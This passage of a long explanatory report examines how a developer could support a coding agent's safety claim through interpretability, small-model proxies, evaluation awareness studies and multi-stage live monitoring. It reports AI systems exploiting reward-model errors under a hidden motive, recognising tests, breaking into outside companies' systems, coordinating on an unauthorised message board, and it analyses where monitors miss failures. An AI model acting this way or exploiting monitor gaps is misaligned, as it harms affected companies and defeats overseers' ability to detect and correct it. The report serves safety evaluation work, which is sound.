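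Apart from a scaling factor, the model's final score for each possible next token is the sum of direct contributions from its components, and a single run shows all of these contributions. Chinchilla has 5,200 components (5,120 attention heads and 80 other blocks), and 45 of them accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the correct letter's score. Lieberum and colleagues then used activation patching, in which they replaced a component's output with its output on a different question and measured how the answer changed. Patching needs a separate run for each component, so testing 5,200 components on a full session of the coding agent would cost $52,000.

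The techniques worked on a large model, but the resulting explanation was incomplete. Some of the 45 components seemed to look for "the Nth item in the list". This explained their behaviour well with the usual labels A to D, but only partly when the researchers used random letters as labels. The two components with the largest direct contributions also had much smaller effects when patched, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain. A label for a feature could likewise fit ordinary text but not unusual inputs, so the developer should check it on both.

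Researchers now often trace features rather than whole components. They use transcoders, which are related to autoencoders and imitate a layer's computation, to graph how features influenced one another in producing a single output token. In preliminary work, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to have harmful plans. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1% after they added a statement of harmful intent. They traced the drop to one refusal-related feature that reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that they had found most of the cause.

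Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph on a case closer to the coding agent's work. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the graph, the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's result.

A transcoder that traces features across layers can be larger than the model it inspects. In the most thorough design, each feature can contribute to every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. A million features spread over the large version's 80 layers would require over 400 billion parameters, four times as many as the agent has. McDougall and colleagues trained this kind of transcoder only for their two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

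An analyst also has to interpret each graph. If each graph takes two hours, interpreting one for each of the 500 test tasks takes 1,000 hours, and each graph explains only one token of a million-token session.

### Can machines do the reading?

Optimists think that automation will remove most of this human work. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that much of the expensive tooling is unnecessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that people can already understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and can use large numbers of AI agents to test the explanations. If that is right, the developer could skip the autoencoders and label the neurons directly.

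testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises Goodfire's evidence. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, most neurons seemed to have a single function, and automatic explanations predicted when neurons would be active. The post also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on their models, whose designs are secret. By Bushnaq's argument, even a small rise in prediction error can represent a large loss of ability in a strong model. "Most" also leaves a lot of neurons. The large version would have about 3.3 million if it has a typical design, so understanding 99% of them would leave 33,000 unexplained.

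Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which automate the reading of a model's activations. One copy of the model turns a layer's activations into a short description, and another copy tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery accurate. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

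Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing one layer at every token of a coding session would cost $5,000, compared with $10 for the session itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. The descriptions also contain many false details, such as the name of a historical document that does not appear in the text. Claims about general themes, and claims that recur at several tokens, are more likely to be true. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*) is a cheaper alternative that reads out the concepts at each layer with a single table of weights.

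An auditing experiment compared the new tool with sparse autoencoders on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the reward model, which scores answers during training. For example, this version added chocolate to recipes because the reward model supposedly liked that. AI auditors with the new tool could identify this hidden motive without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual quirks such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive behind them.

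### Showing that something is absent

One clear sign of a problem can be enough to act on, but showing that a model has no such problem requires an explanation that leaves out nothing important. In the auditing experiment, descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model included some of the quirks but never the motive. An auditor who examined only that layer might have concluded that the model had no such motive.

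The tool even missed suspicions that the model had put into words. In the blackmail test, it found signs of suspicion in fewer transcripts than reading the output did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, which may explain some of the misses, but openly stated suspicions were also missing from the descriptions of tokens right next to them.

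Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. Suppose the agent has an internal state that occurs just before it destroys data, at a single token in one of every million sessions. If each session is a million tokens long, that is one token in a trillion. A sample of 8 billion tokens would probably not include it, and an autoencoder trained on that sample would then have no examples from which to learn a feature for it.

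To rule out a behaviour on every possible input, researchers would have to read the model's computation from its weights, as programmers read source code. One obstacle is that many connections between features look important in the weights but do nothing useful in practice. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, were still studying this problem in a model with a single layer. Compact proofs, covered earlier, have a related difficulty because they must assume the worst case for everything they leave unexplained.

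The largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations for now. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that doesn't show up in the model's text, and finding the causes of past incidents. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Both teams are prioritising work that will be useful soonest, which doesn't show that complete explanations are impossible. But a developer who needs evidence of absence in the next year or so can't count on getting it from these tools.

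The coding agent's developer can still use internal evidence to correct the behavioural evidence. If a well-tested probe finds signs of suspicion in 30,000 of the 100,000 clean sessions, at most 70,000 should count towards the claim, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 33,000 to one in 23,000. If the probe finds none, the limit stays the same.

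## Judging whether results on small models carry over to large ones

The developer of the coding agent can try most of these methods on the small version. But the large version has 100 times as many parameters and took 75,000 times as much computation to train, so a result on the small version may be poor evidence about the large one.

Some types of results carry over more easily than others. Suppose the developer trains both versions with two different data filters, then measures how often each agent deletes files without permission in a deliberately difficult test. The claim allows a rate of at most 3%.

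| | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1% | 4% |
| Filter B | 2% | 8% |

Filter A is better at both sizes, so the ranking carries over. The magnitude doesn't carry over, although the developer might have predicted the fourfold rise by measuring several sizes and fitting a curve. The verdict reverses, because both filters pass on the small version and fail on the large one. Most of the encouraging research is about rankings, but the developer's claim depends on the verdict.

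### Ranking training datasets

Researchers have studied rankings most thoroughly for training data. Developers have to choose this data before every large training run, and they usually compare the options on a proxy model, a smaller model that stands in for the large one.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how often small models can be used to predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. The study trained 1,050 language models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Results from the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better dataset at the largest size for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and took about 2% as much computation as training the largest models. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Some of those pairs may have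 no clear winner, since the accuracy of the largest models trained on the same data varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes, and none led to better choices of dataset than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same amount of computation.

How small the proxy can be depends on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with 100,000 times less computation than the largest ones still gave useful rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only useful rankings came from partly trained copies of the full-size models. On many tests, small models gave better rankings when the researchers scored the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. With such scores, 0.01% of the computation was enough to get over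 80% of pairs right on several benchmarks, including two for programming.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models on 10 datasets and compared their prediction errors on six tests. The errors of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. This was true even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. Models with 40 million parameters, trained with 1/370 as much computation as the largest models, tracked the largest models poorly on two tests.

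How small a proxy can be also depends on its use. When Khaddaj and colleagues traced an image classifier's outputs to its training images, proxies 1,000 times smaller did almost as well as the full-size model, scoring 0.19 instead of 0.21, though neither was very accurate given that a perfect score is 1. When they used proxies to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit started to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of that model's computation, though the selected text was still much better than random text.

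### When the ranking depends on the settings

*DataDecide* set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, according to model size and did not vary it between datasets. In practice, a developer would tune it to their chosen dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that this tuning can change which dataset is best. With a model of 125 million parameters, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of a public dataset and a version of it with more duplicates removed.

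Their explanation starts from a single training step. A step with learning rate η reduces the test error by roughly

**aη − bη²**

where a measures how well the step suits the test, and b how quickly the error starts to rise again if the step is too long. Suppose dataset A has a = 3 and b = 2, while dataset B has a = 2 and b = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, A reduces the error by 0.28 and B by 0.195, so A looks better. With a learning rate of 1, A reduces it by 1 and B by 1.5.

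Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models with a learning rate at least 30 times smaller than usual, so that the second term hardly matters. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the proxy and a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model to over 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The formula explains why rankings flip, but not why the ranking at a tiny learning rate should be correct. In the example that ranking is wrong, because with the best learning rate for each dataset, B reduces the error by 2 and A by only 1.125. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments and from a proof for a simplified type of network.

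None of these text experiments used a model larger than the small version of the coding agent. The developer also trained the large version on 150 tokens per parameter and the small one on 20, so the two differ in more than size. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that experiments on proxies can't show whether their results hold at a larger scale unless someone also checks with larger models.

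### Extrapolating a curve

A developer who needs a number can measure models of several sizes and fit a curve. For prediction error, researchers usually use

**error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ**

where N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the measurements. This can work very well. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with 1,000 times less computation. Some curves are even flat, like the number of planted documents needed to poison a model, which stayed near 250 at every size tested.

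Many researchers distrust curves fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning for much of the trouble. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. The result depended on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size:

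| Combinations tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible curve |
| 16 | too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | clear curve, poor predictions |
| 256 | accurate curve |

Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best possible result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With so little tuning, small models tend to look worse than they are, which distorts the scaling curve. Tuning them properly is practical because each of the smallest models trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. But Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors grow when a curve is extended, and recommend using small experiments to learn how a design behaves rather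 than to predict exact values.

A safety claim needs a curve showing how behaviour changes with scale, which is usually less regular than the curve for prediction error. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) reviewed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale and found that it closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

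Larger models can do worse than small ones on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66% on these problems and the large ones 42%. Selecting problems on which the small models did better probably exaggerates the gap, but a developer who assumed that every score improves with size would still sometimes be wrong.

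A large model can also fail about as often as a small one, but on different cases. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested whether language models could learn the direction of cause and effect in a series of artificial worlds. One training method produced reversed answers in 19 of 50 worlds when the model had 25 million parameters and in 14 of 44 when it had 1 billion, a similar rate. But of 17 worlds where the small model gave reversed answers, the larger one did so in only 6, about as many as expected by chance. If the coding agent behaves like this, the tasks on which the small version deletes files would be no better than randomly chosen tasks for testing the large one.

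### How a curve can miss a threshold

Small models can follow a regular trend that doesn't indicate what a large model will do. Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row to copy a customer's database to an outside server. Its error rate per step is 50% at 1 billion parameters and halves each time the parameter count quadruples.

| Parameters | Error rate per step | Success on all 20 steps |
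|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 2 billion | 35% | 0.02% |
| 4 billion | 25% | 0.3% |
| 100 billion | 5% | 36% |

The developer tests the three smaller sizes on 100 such tasks each. There is a 72% chance that none of them succeeds on any task. If the developer then extrapolates from the three zeros, they will predict that the large version won't succeed either, but it would succeed more than a third of the time.

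Measuring each step separately would have revealed the trend. Error rates of 50%, 35% and 25% fit a curve that reaches 5% at 100 billion parameters, which gives the correct prediction of 36%. This is probably one reason scoring the probability of the right answer worked so well for Magnusson and colleagues. On three of their benchmarks, small models gave uninformative rankings up to a certain amount of computation, then steadily better ones.

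This solution works only if the developer knows which smaller skill to measure and that skill keeps improving at the same rate. König and colleagues note that an emergent behaviour by definition appears only above a certain scale, so it can't be studied with proxies below that scale. For example, if the large version behaves well only because it recognises a test, testing a small version that can't recognise tests wouldn't reveal this.

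### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

If larger models are better at recognising tests, test results become less trustworthy as models become more capable. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for this trend in 15 models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They built a probe for each layer from 203 pairs of contrasting examples, then checked how well it separated test prompts from ordinary ones in another set of 400. The best probe tended to do better in larger models, and they describe the increase as a power law that could help forecast deceptive behaviour in future models.

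The evidence for such a law is weak. The main analysis excludes the Qwen models, partly because earlier work suggested that they had seen benchmark questions in training. The Qwen results did not show the expected rise. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results also favours larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used similar probes on 11 models, with more sizes from some of the families. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. The table shows results for seven of the models. An AUC of 0.5 again means guessing.

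| Model | Best probe (AUC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |

In the Qwen family, the signal rises, falls and partly recovers. In the Gemma family, it falls steadily. A curve fitted to the two smaller Gemma models would therefore correctly predict a decline, while the trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues would predict a rise. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the test questions and found no sign of it.

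The best layer also moved, from near the end of the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to the first few layers of the one with 32 billion. The developer of the coding agent therefore can't find a good layer in the small version and assume that the corresponding layer will work in the large one.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a recognisable difference between test and deployment prompts in all six open-weight models it examined, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. This suggests that the difference is common, but doesn't establish how it changes with model size. Probes also show only that information is present in a model, and the model may not use it.

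More worryingly, the news site Transformer reports that in its written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so the true rate of test awareness may be even higher. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this awareness made its own tests less useful.

A model may behave differently from its predecessor because developers changed the training, not because they changed the size. Suppose an agent works equally hard on safety research and other research, but extra reinforcement learning makes its successor work less hard on safety research. A developer who relied on the first agent's test results would wrongly clear the second, even if both were the same size.

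### Tests that no longer set a limit

A test suite that can establish a weaker model's limits may be too easy to establish a stronger one's. To show that an agent can't complete tasks of a certain difficulty, evaluators need to see it fail tasks that are no harder than that. If the agent usually completes the suite's hardest task, which takes a person 20 hours, its limit might be 30 hours or 300.

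METR faced this problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 software tasks. The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could do. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged the results consistent with the trend from earlier models, and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported this judgment. This is a reasonable estimate of the model's limit, but it is extrapolated rather than measured.

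Writing harder tasks helps only until models catch up. In January, METR (2026) had just updated its task suite and was already working to raise the ceiling of its measurements. Benchmark shortcuts have a similar problem, because they fail on models better than those used to build them. The coding agent's developer will probably face it too, since tasks that challenge the small version may be trivial for the large one.

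### Methods found by automated researchers

Alignment methods train a model to behave as its developers intend. Researchers can test directly whether such a method transfers by developing it on a small model and then trying it on a large one. AI agents now do some of this research, and Anthropic has twice tested the agents' methods on larger models.

The first study, from April 2026, was about training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, as people may have to do with models more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. They measured success as

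**gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)**

where the best score is what the student achieves when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the best score is 80, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In the study summarised in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, but they had optimised their methods on one set of chat data. The best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse. So the methods did not always carry over to new data, even when the model was no larger.

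Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat data. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it had recovered 0.78, well below the best result of 0.97.

The method corrects the teacher's labels by checking which of two replies the stronger model prefers. On the production data, Sonnet's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they made the model choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first. The trial therefore shows that one version of one method failed, but gives little evidence about whether the other methods would have worked.

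*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and could train each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. They optimised performance on three to five benchmarks for each problem, and methods that improved results on all of them scored higher.

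Chen and colleagues then applied a selected method for each problem to a larger model and tested it on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over for all ten problems.

| | April trial | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Models used to find the method | 0.5 billion (teacher) and 4 billion (student) | 2 to 7 billion |
| What the agents optimised | one chat dataset | three to five benchmarks per problem |
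| Methods tried on a larger model | one | one for each of ten problems |
| Larger model | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size |
| Other changes | new data and training system | different open model |
| Result | no clear improvement | improvements carried over |

The studies are compatible, because the April trial changed much more than model size. The August agents also had to improve several benchmarks at once, which seems to have mattered. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimise only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes, the winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark but 2% and −12% on two others. They also found that methods optimised on one benchmark of disguised harmful requests made almost no difference, on average, to results on the others.

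For the August result, the researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose between the leading methods, so its scores may be slightly too favorable. Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model, is a fairer check because the researchers did not use its scores to select anything. Petri also rated the larger models at least as safe after training as before.

The evidence that the methods did no harm is weaker. On the original models, instruction-following scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten problems, yet all five methods passed the check for lost abilities. That check used only 200 instruction-following prompts, so it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points.

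Most importantly, a model 4.7 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model would have only 33 billion parameters. The August study is good evidence that such methods can still work after a modest increase in model size, but the coding agent's developer needs one that still works after a hundredfold increase.

A developer can avoid the question of transfer by searching on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues did this with models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, and with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. For the Claude checkpoint, an agent built on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Nobody moved a method from one model size to another, so these runs are not evidence that methods transfer. At the prices assumed earlier, 50 rounds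 of fine-tuning and testing on the large version of the coding agent would cost about $265,000, less than a thousandth of that version's training cost.

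## Scoring a live deployment

Customers use the large version of the coding agent in its current scaffold on their own work, so their sessions are direct evidence about the developer's claim. To use that evidence, the developer needs a monitor, which automatically scores the agent's activity during real use.

A monitor can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions.

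### Every session, a sample, or a cheap first pass

The simplest plan is to use a judge model as large as the agent to read every session. That would cost as much as running the agent, $100 million a day. The developer can reduce the cost by having the judge read only a random sample, or by having a small scorer read everything and pass only flagged sessions to the judge.

The table assumes that the agent destroys data in one session in a million, which is the limit in the claim and amounts to 10 losses a day. It also assumes that no scorer misses anything, and that the small scorer has 1 billion parameters and flags 0.1% of sessions.

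| Method | Sessions the large judge reads | Cost per day | Losses found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge reads everything | 10 million | $100 million | 10 |
| Large judge reads a random 1% | 100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Small scorer first, then large judge | 10,000 | $1.1 million | 10 |

The last two methods cost about the same. The sample finds only one in every hundred losses, but it is better for measuring how common a problem is. If a bad update raised the failure rate to one in 10,000, the sample would contain about 10 losses on the first day. Over 30 days, it would include 3 million sessions. If none of them contained a loss, that would be enough to support the developer's claim by the rule of three. Judging them would cost $30 million, the same as running the test before release, but the sessions would be real.

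### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of sessions sounds very accurate. With 10 million sessions a day, though, it raises about 10,000 false alarms to find at most 10 losses. The share of alarms that are real is

**rs / (rs + f(1 − r))**

where r is the failure rate, s is the share of failures the monitor catches, and f is the share of clean sessions it wrongly flags. Even if the monitor catches every loss, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to be about one in a million, the same as the failure rate.

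Failure rates this low are realistic. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (two per million) and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. These figures count only what the monitors caught. They are also rates per completion, and a long session contains many completions if each one is a single reply.

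A monitor that scores every token needs an even lower false-alarm rate. If it flags a session whenever any of the million tokens scores too high, keeping false alarms to 0.1% of sessions allows only about one false alarm per billion tokens, assuming errors are independent. In practice, neighbouring tokens will often trigger the monitor together, so the per-token rate can be somewhat higher.

People can't read 10,000 flagged sessions a day. At the pace assumed earlier, a million-token session takes 50 hours to read, so the developer would need 62,500 reviewers working eight hours a day. A second stage has to remove most of the false alarms before people review the rest.

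Ten reviewers have a combined 80 hours a day, which isn't enough to read two full sessions. But if the second stage also picks out the 10,000 tokens around the suspected deletion, each review takes half an hour and the team can do 160 a day. The second stage must therefore show reviewers where to look and discard at least 98.5% of the false alarms, while keeping nearly all the real losses.

Two-stage scoring would work, for example, if the small scorer caught 90% of losses, and the large judge then caught 90% of the losses that reached it and wrongly passed on 1% of the false alarms.

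| Stage | False alarms left | Real losses left (of 10) | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scorer reads every session | 10,000 | 9 | $1 million |
| Large judge reads flagged sessions | 100 | 8.1 | $100,000 |
| People read excerpts | 0 | 8.1 | 54 hours of work |

The 1% false-positive rate is hard to achieve because the judge reviews only sessions that another scorer has already flagged as suspicious. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions might wrongly flag 20% of these, which would leave 2,000 false alarms and about 1,000 hours of reading a day. The developer should therefore measure the judge's error rate on flagged sessions rather than on a random sample.

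Each stage also misses some real failures. The developer could make the small scorer more sensitive, so that it flags 1% of sessions and catches more of them. The judge would then have to read 100,000 sessions a day, at a cost of $1 million, and discard 99.9% of the false alarms to keep the reviewers' workload the same.

### Counting the losses nobody flagged

Randomly sampling the unflagged sessions does little to help count the losses the monitor misses, because those losses are so rare. Even if the judge read 100,000 of these sessions and found no losses, the monitor could still be missing up to about 300 a day, by the rule of three.

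Customer complaints are more useful because they are a separate source of detections. Suppose that in one month the monitor finds 240 losses and customers report 150, with 120 on both lists. The monitor caught 120 of the 150 losses that customers reported, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all losses, there were about 300 in total.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that customers are as likely to report a loss that the monitor missed as one that it caught. If customers and the monitor tend to miss the same losses, such as those of files that nobody has opened for years, the true total is higher than the estimate.

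### Ruling out most sessions first

The number of false alarms also depends on how many sessions the monitor scores. If the developer can first rule out sessions that couldn't contain the failure, the monitor will raise fewer false alarms even if its accuracy stays the same.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a very large search of this kind. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages:

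1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents, which involved seven separate runs, and no others as severe.

The coding agent's developer could similarly use ordinary software in the scaffold to log every time a file is deleted or overwritten. If 2% of sessions contain either, the large judge would read only 200,000 sessions a day, which costs $2 million. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise 200 false alarms instead of 10,000. Reviewing excerpts from those would take about 100 hours a day, so 13 reviewers could handle them without another automatic stage. But if the agent destroyed data in a way the software doesn't log, every later stage would miss it.

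Anthropic's search is fairly good evidence that break-ins like these were rare in the transcripts it covered, but weaker evidence about how many it missed. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones, and the people who designed Anthropic's search already knew what those incidents looked like.

The choice of transcripts mattered too. An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that set. Anthropic came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A more accurate reviewer would not have caught the incident, because the search did not include those transcripts.

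### How much computation monitoring takes

The best public figure for the compute used by monitoring comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, although this varies substantially between workloads. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

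OpenAI's system also works in stages. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. The investigators use more computation and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

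At the same 20%, monitoring the coding agent would cost $20 million a day, about 18 times as much as the two-stage monitor in the example. OpenAI doesn't break down the 20%, but the classifiers may account for very little of it. At the earlier price for a simple probe, probing one layer in all 10 million sessions would cost about $10 a day, or $800 a day for all 80 layers. If OpenAI's classifiers are similarly small, nearly all of the 20% pays for the investigators. That would be enough money for a judge as large as the monitored model to read a fifth of all its activity.

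That much investigation is plausible for the work OpenAI monitors this way, which is unusually risky. When OpenAI published the figure, it required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any tool use by Astra, which was then unreleased. Some of these runs are hacking tests, in which suspicious activity is normal. Ordinary coding sessions should need fewer investigations, so 20% is probably too high for them.

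The pausing rule would be practical for the coding agent only with a good second stage. In the example, the second stage reduces the alarms to 108 a day, or about one every 13 minutes, and two or three people on duty around the clock could keep up with them. Without it, an alarm would arrive about every nine seconds.

### Blocking an action before it happens

Even a fast alert may come too late to stop a database from being deleted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment during the company's own tests. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

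A blocking monitor for the coding agent would have to score the session before every risky action. Like grading after every tool call, this would cost about $500 a session unless the software reuses earlier work. The developer could also run the monitor only before commands that delete or overwrite data.

False alarms are more disruptive when a monitor blocks actions. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would interrupt 10,000 sessions a day. Instead of ending the session, the scaffold could use the customer as the second stage and ask them to confirm the action, since they know best whether the agent had permission. But an agent working overnight might have to wait until morning, and customers who get too many needless requests may start approving them without reading.

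Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but would have missed the one that concerned Anthropic most.

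These results can reveal gaps, but a handful of known incidents is too few to estimate a detection rate. They also don't include false-alarm rates, which the developer needs to judge whether a monitor would be usable on 10 million sessions a day.

### Reading the record of an incident

After a monitor or an outsider finds a serious failure, someone has to work out what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much work this can take. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board.

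If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, one person would need almost 100 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 per transcript, which would cover reading each one about ten times at the coding agent's price per token.

Reading the transcripts repeatedly is useful because each answer raises new questions, but it requires very fast access. OpenAI eventually raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher limit, reading all the transcripts once would take about ten minutes, compared with 65 hours at 1 million tokens a minute.

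The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set. To check the larger collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other investigators could easily repeat this check on larger deployments, since a sample of 100 is equally informative whatever the size of the record.

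The quality of the reading was harder to check, because the AI readers together produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could verify in six days. One reader left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its AI readers' errors, but that people could not have done the investigation in the time available.

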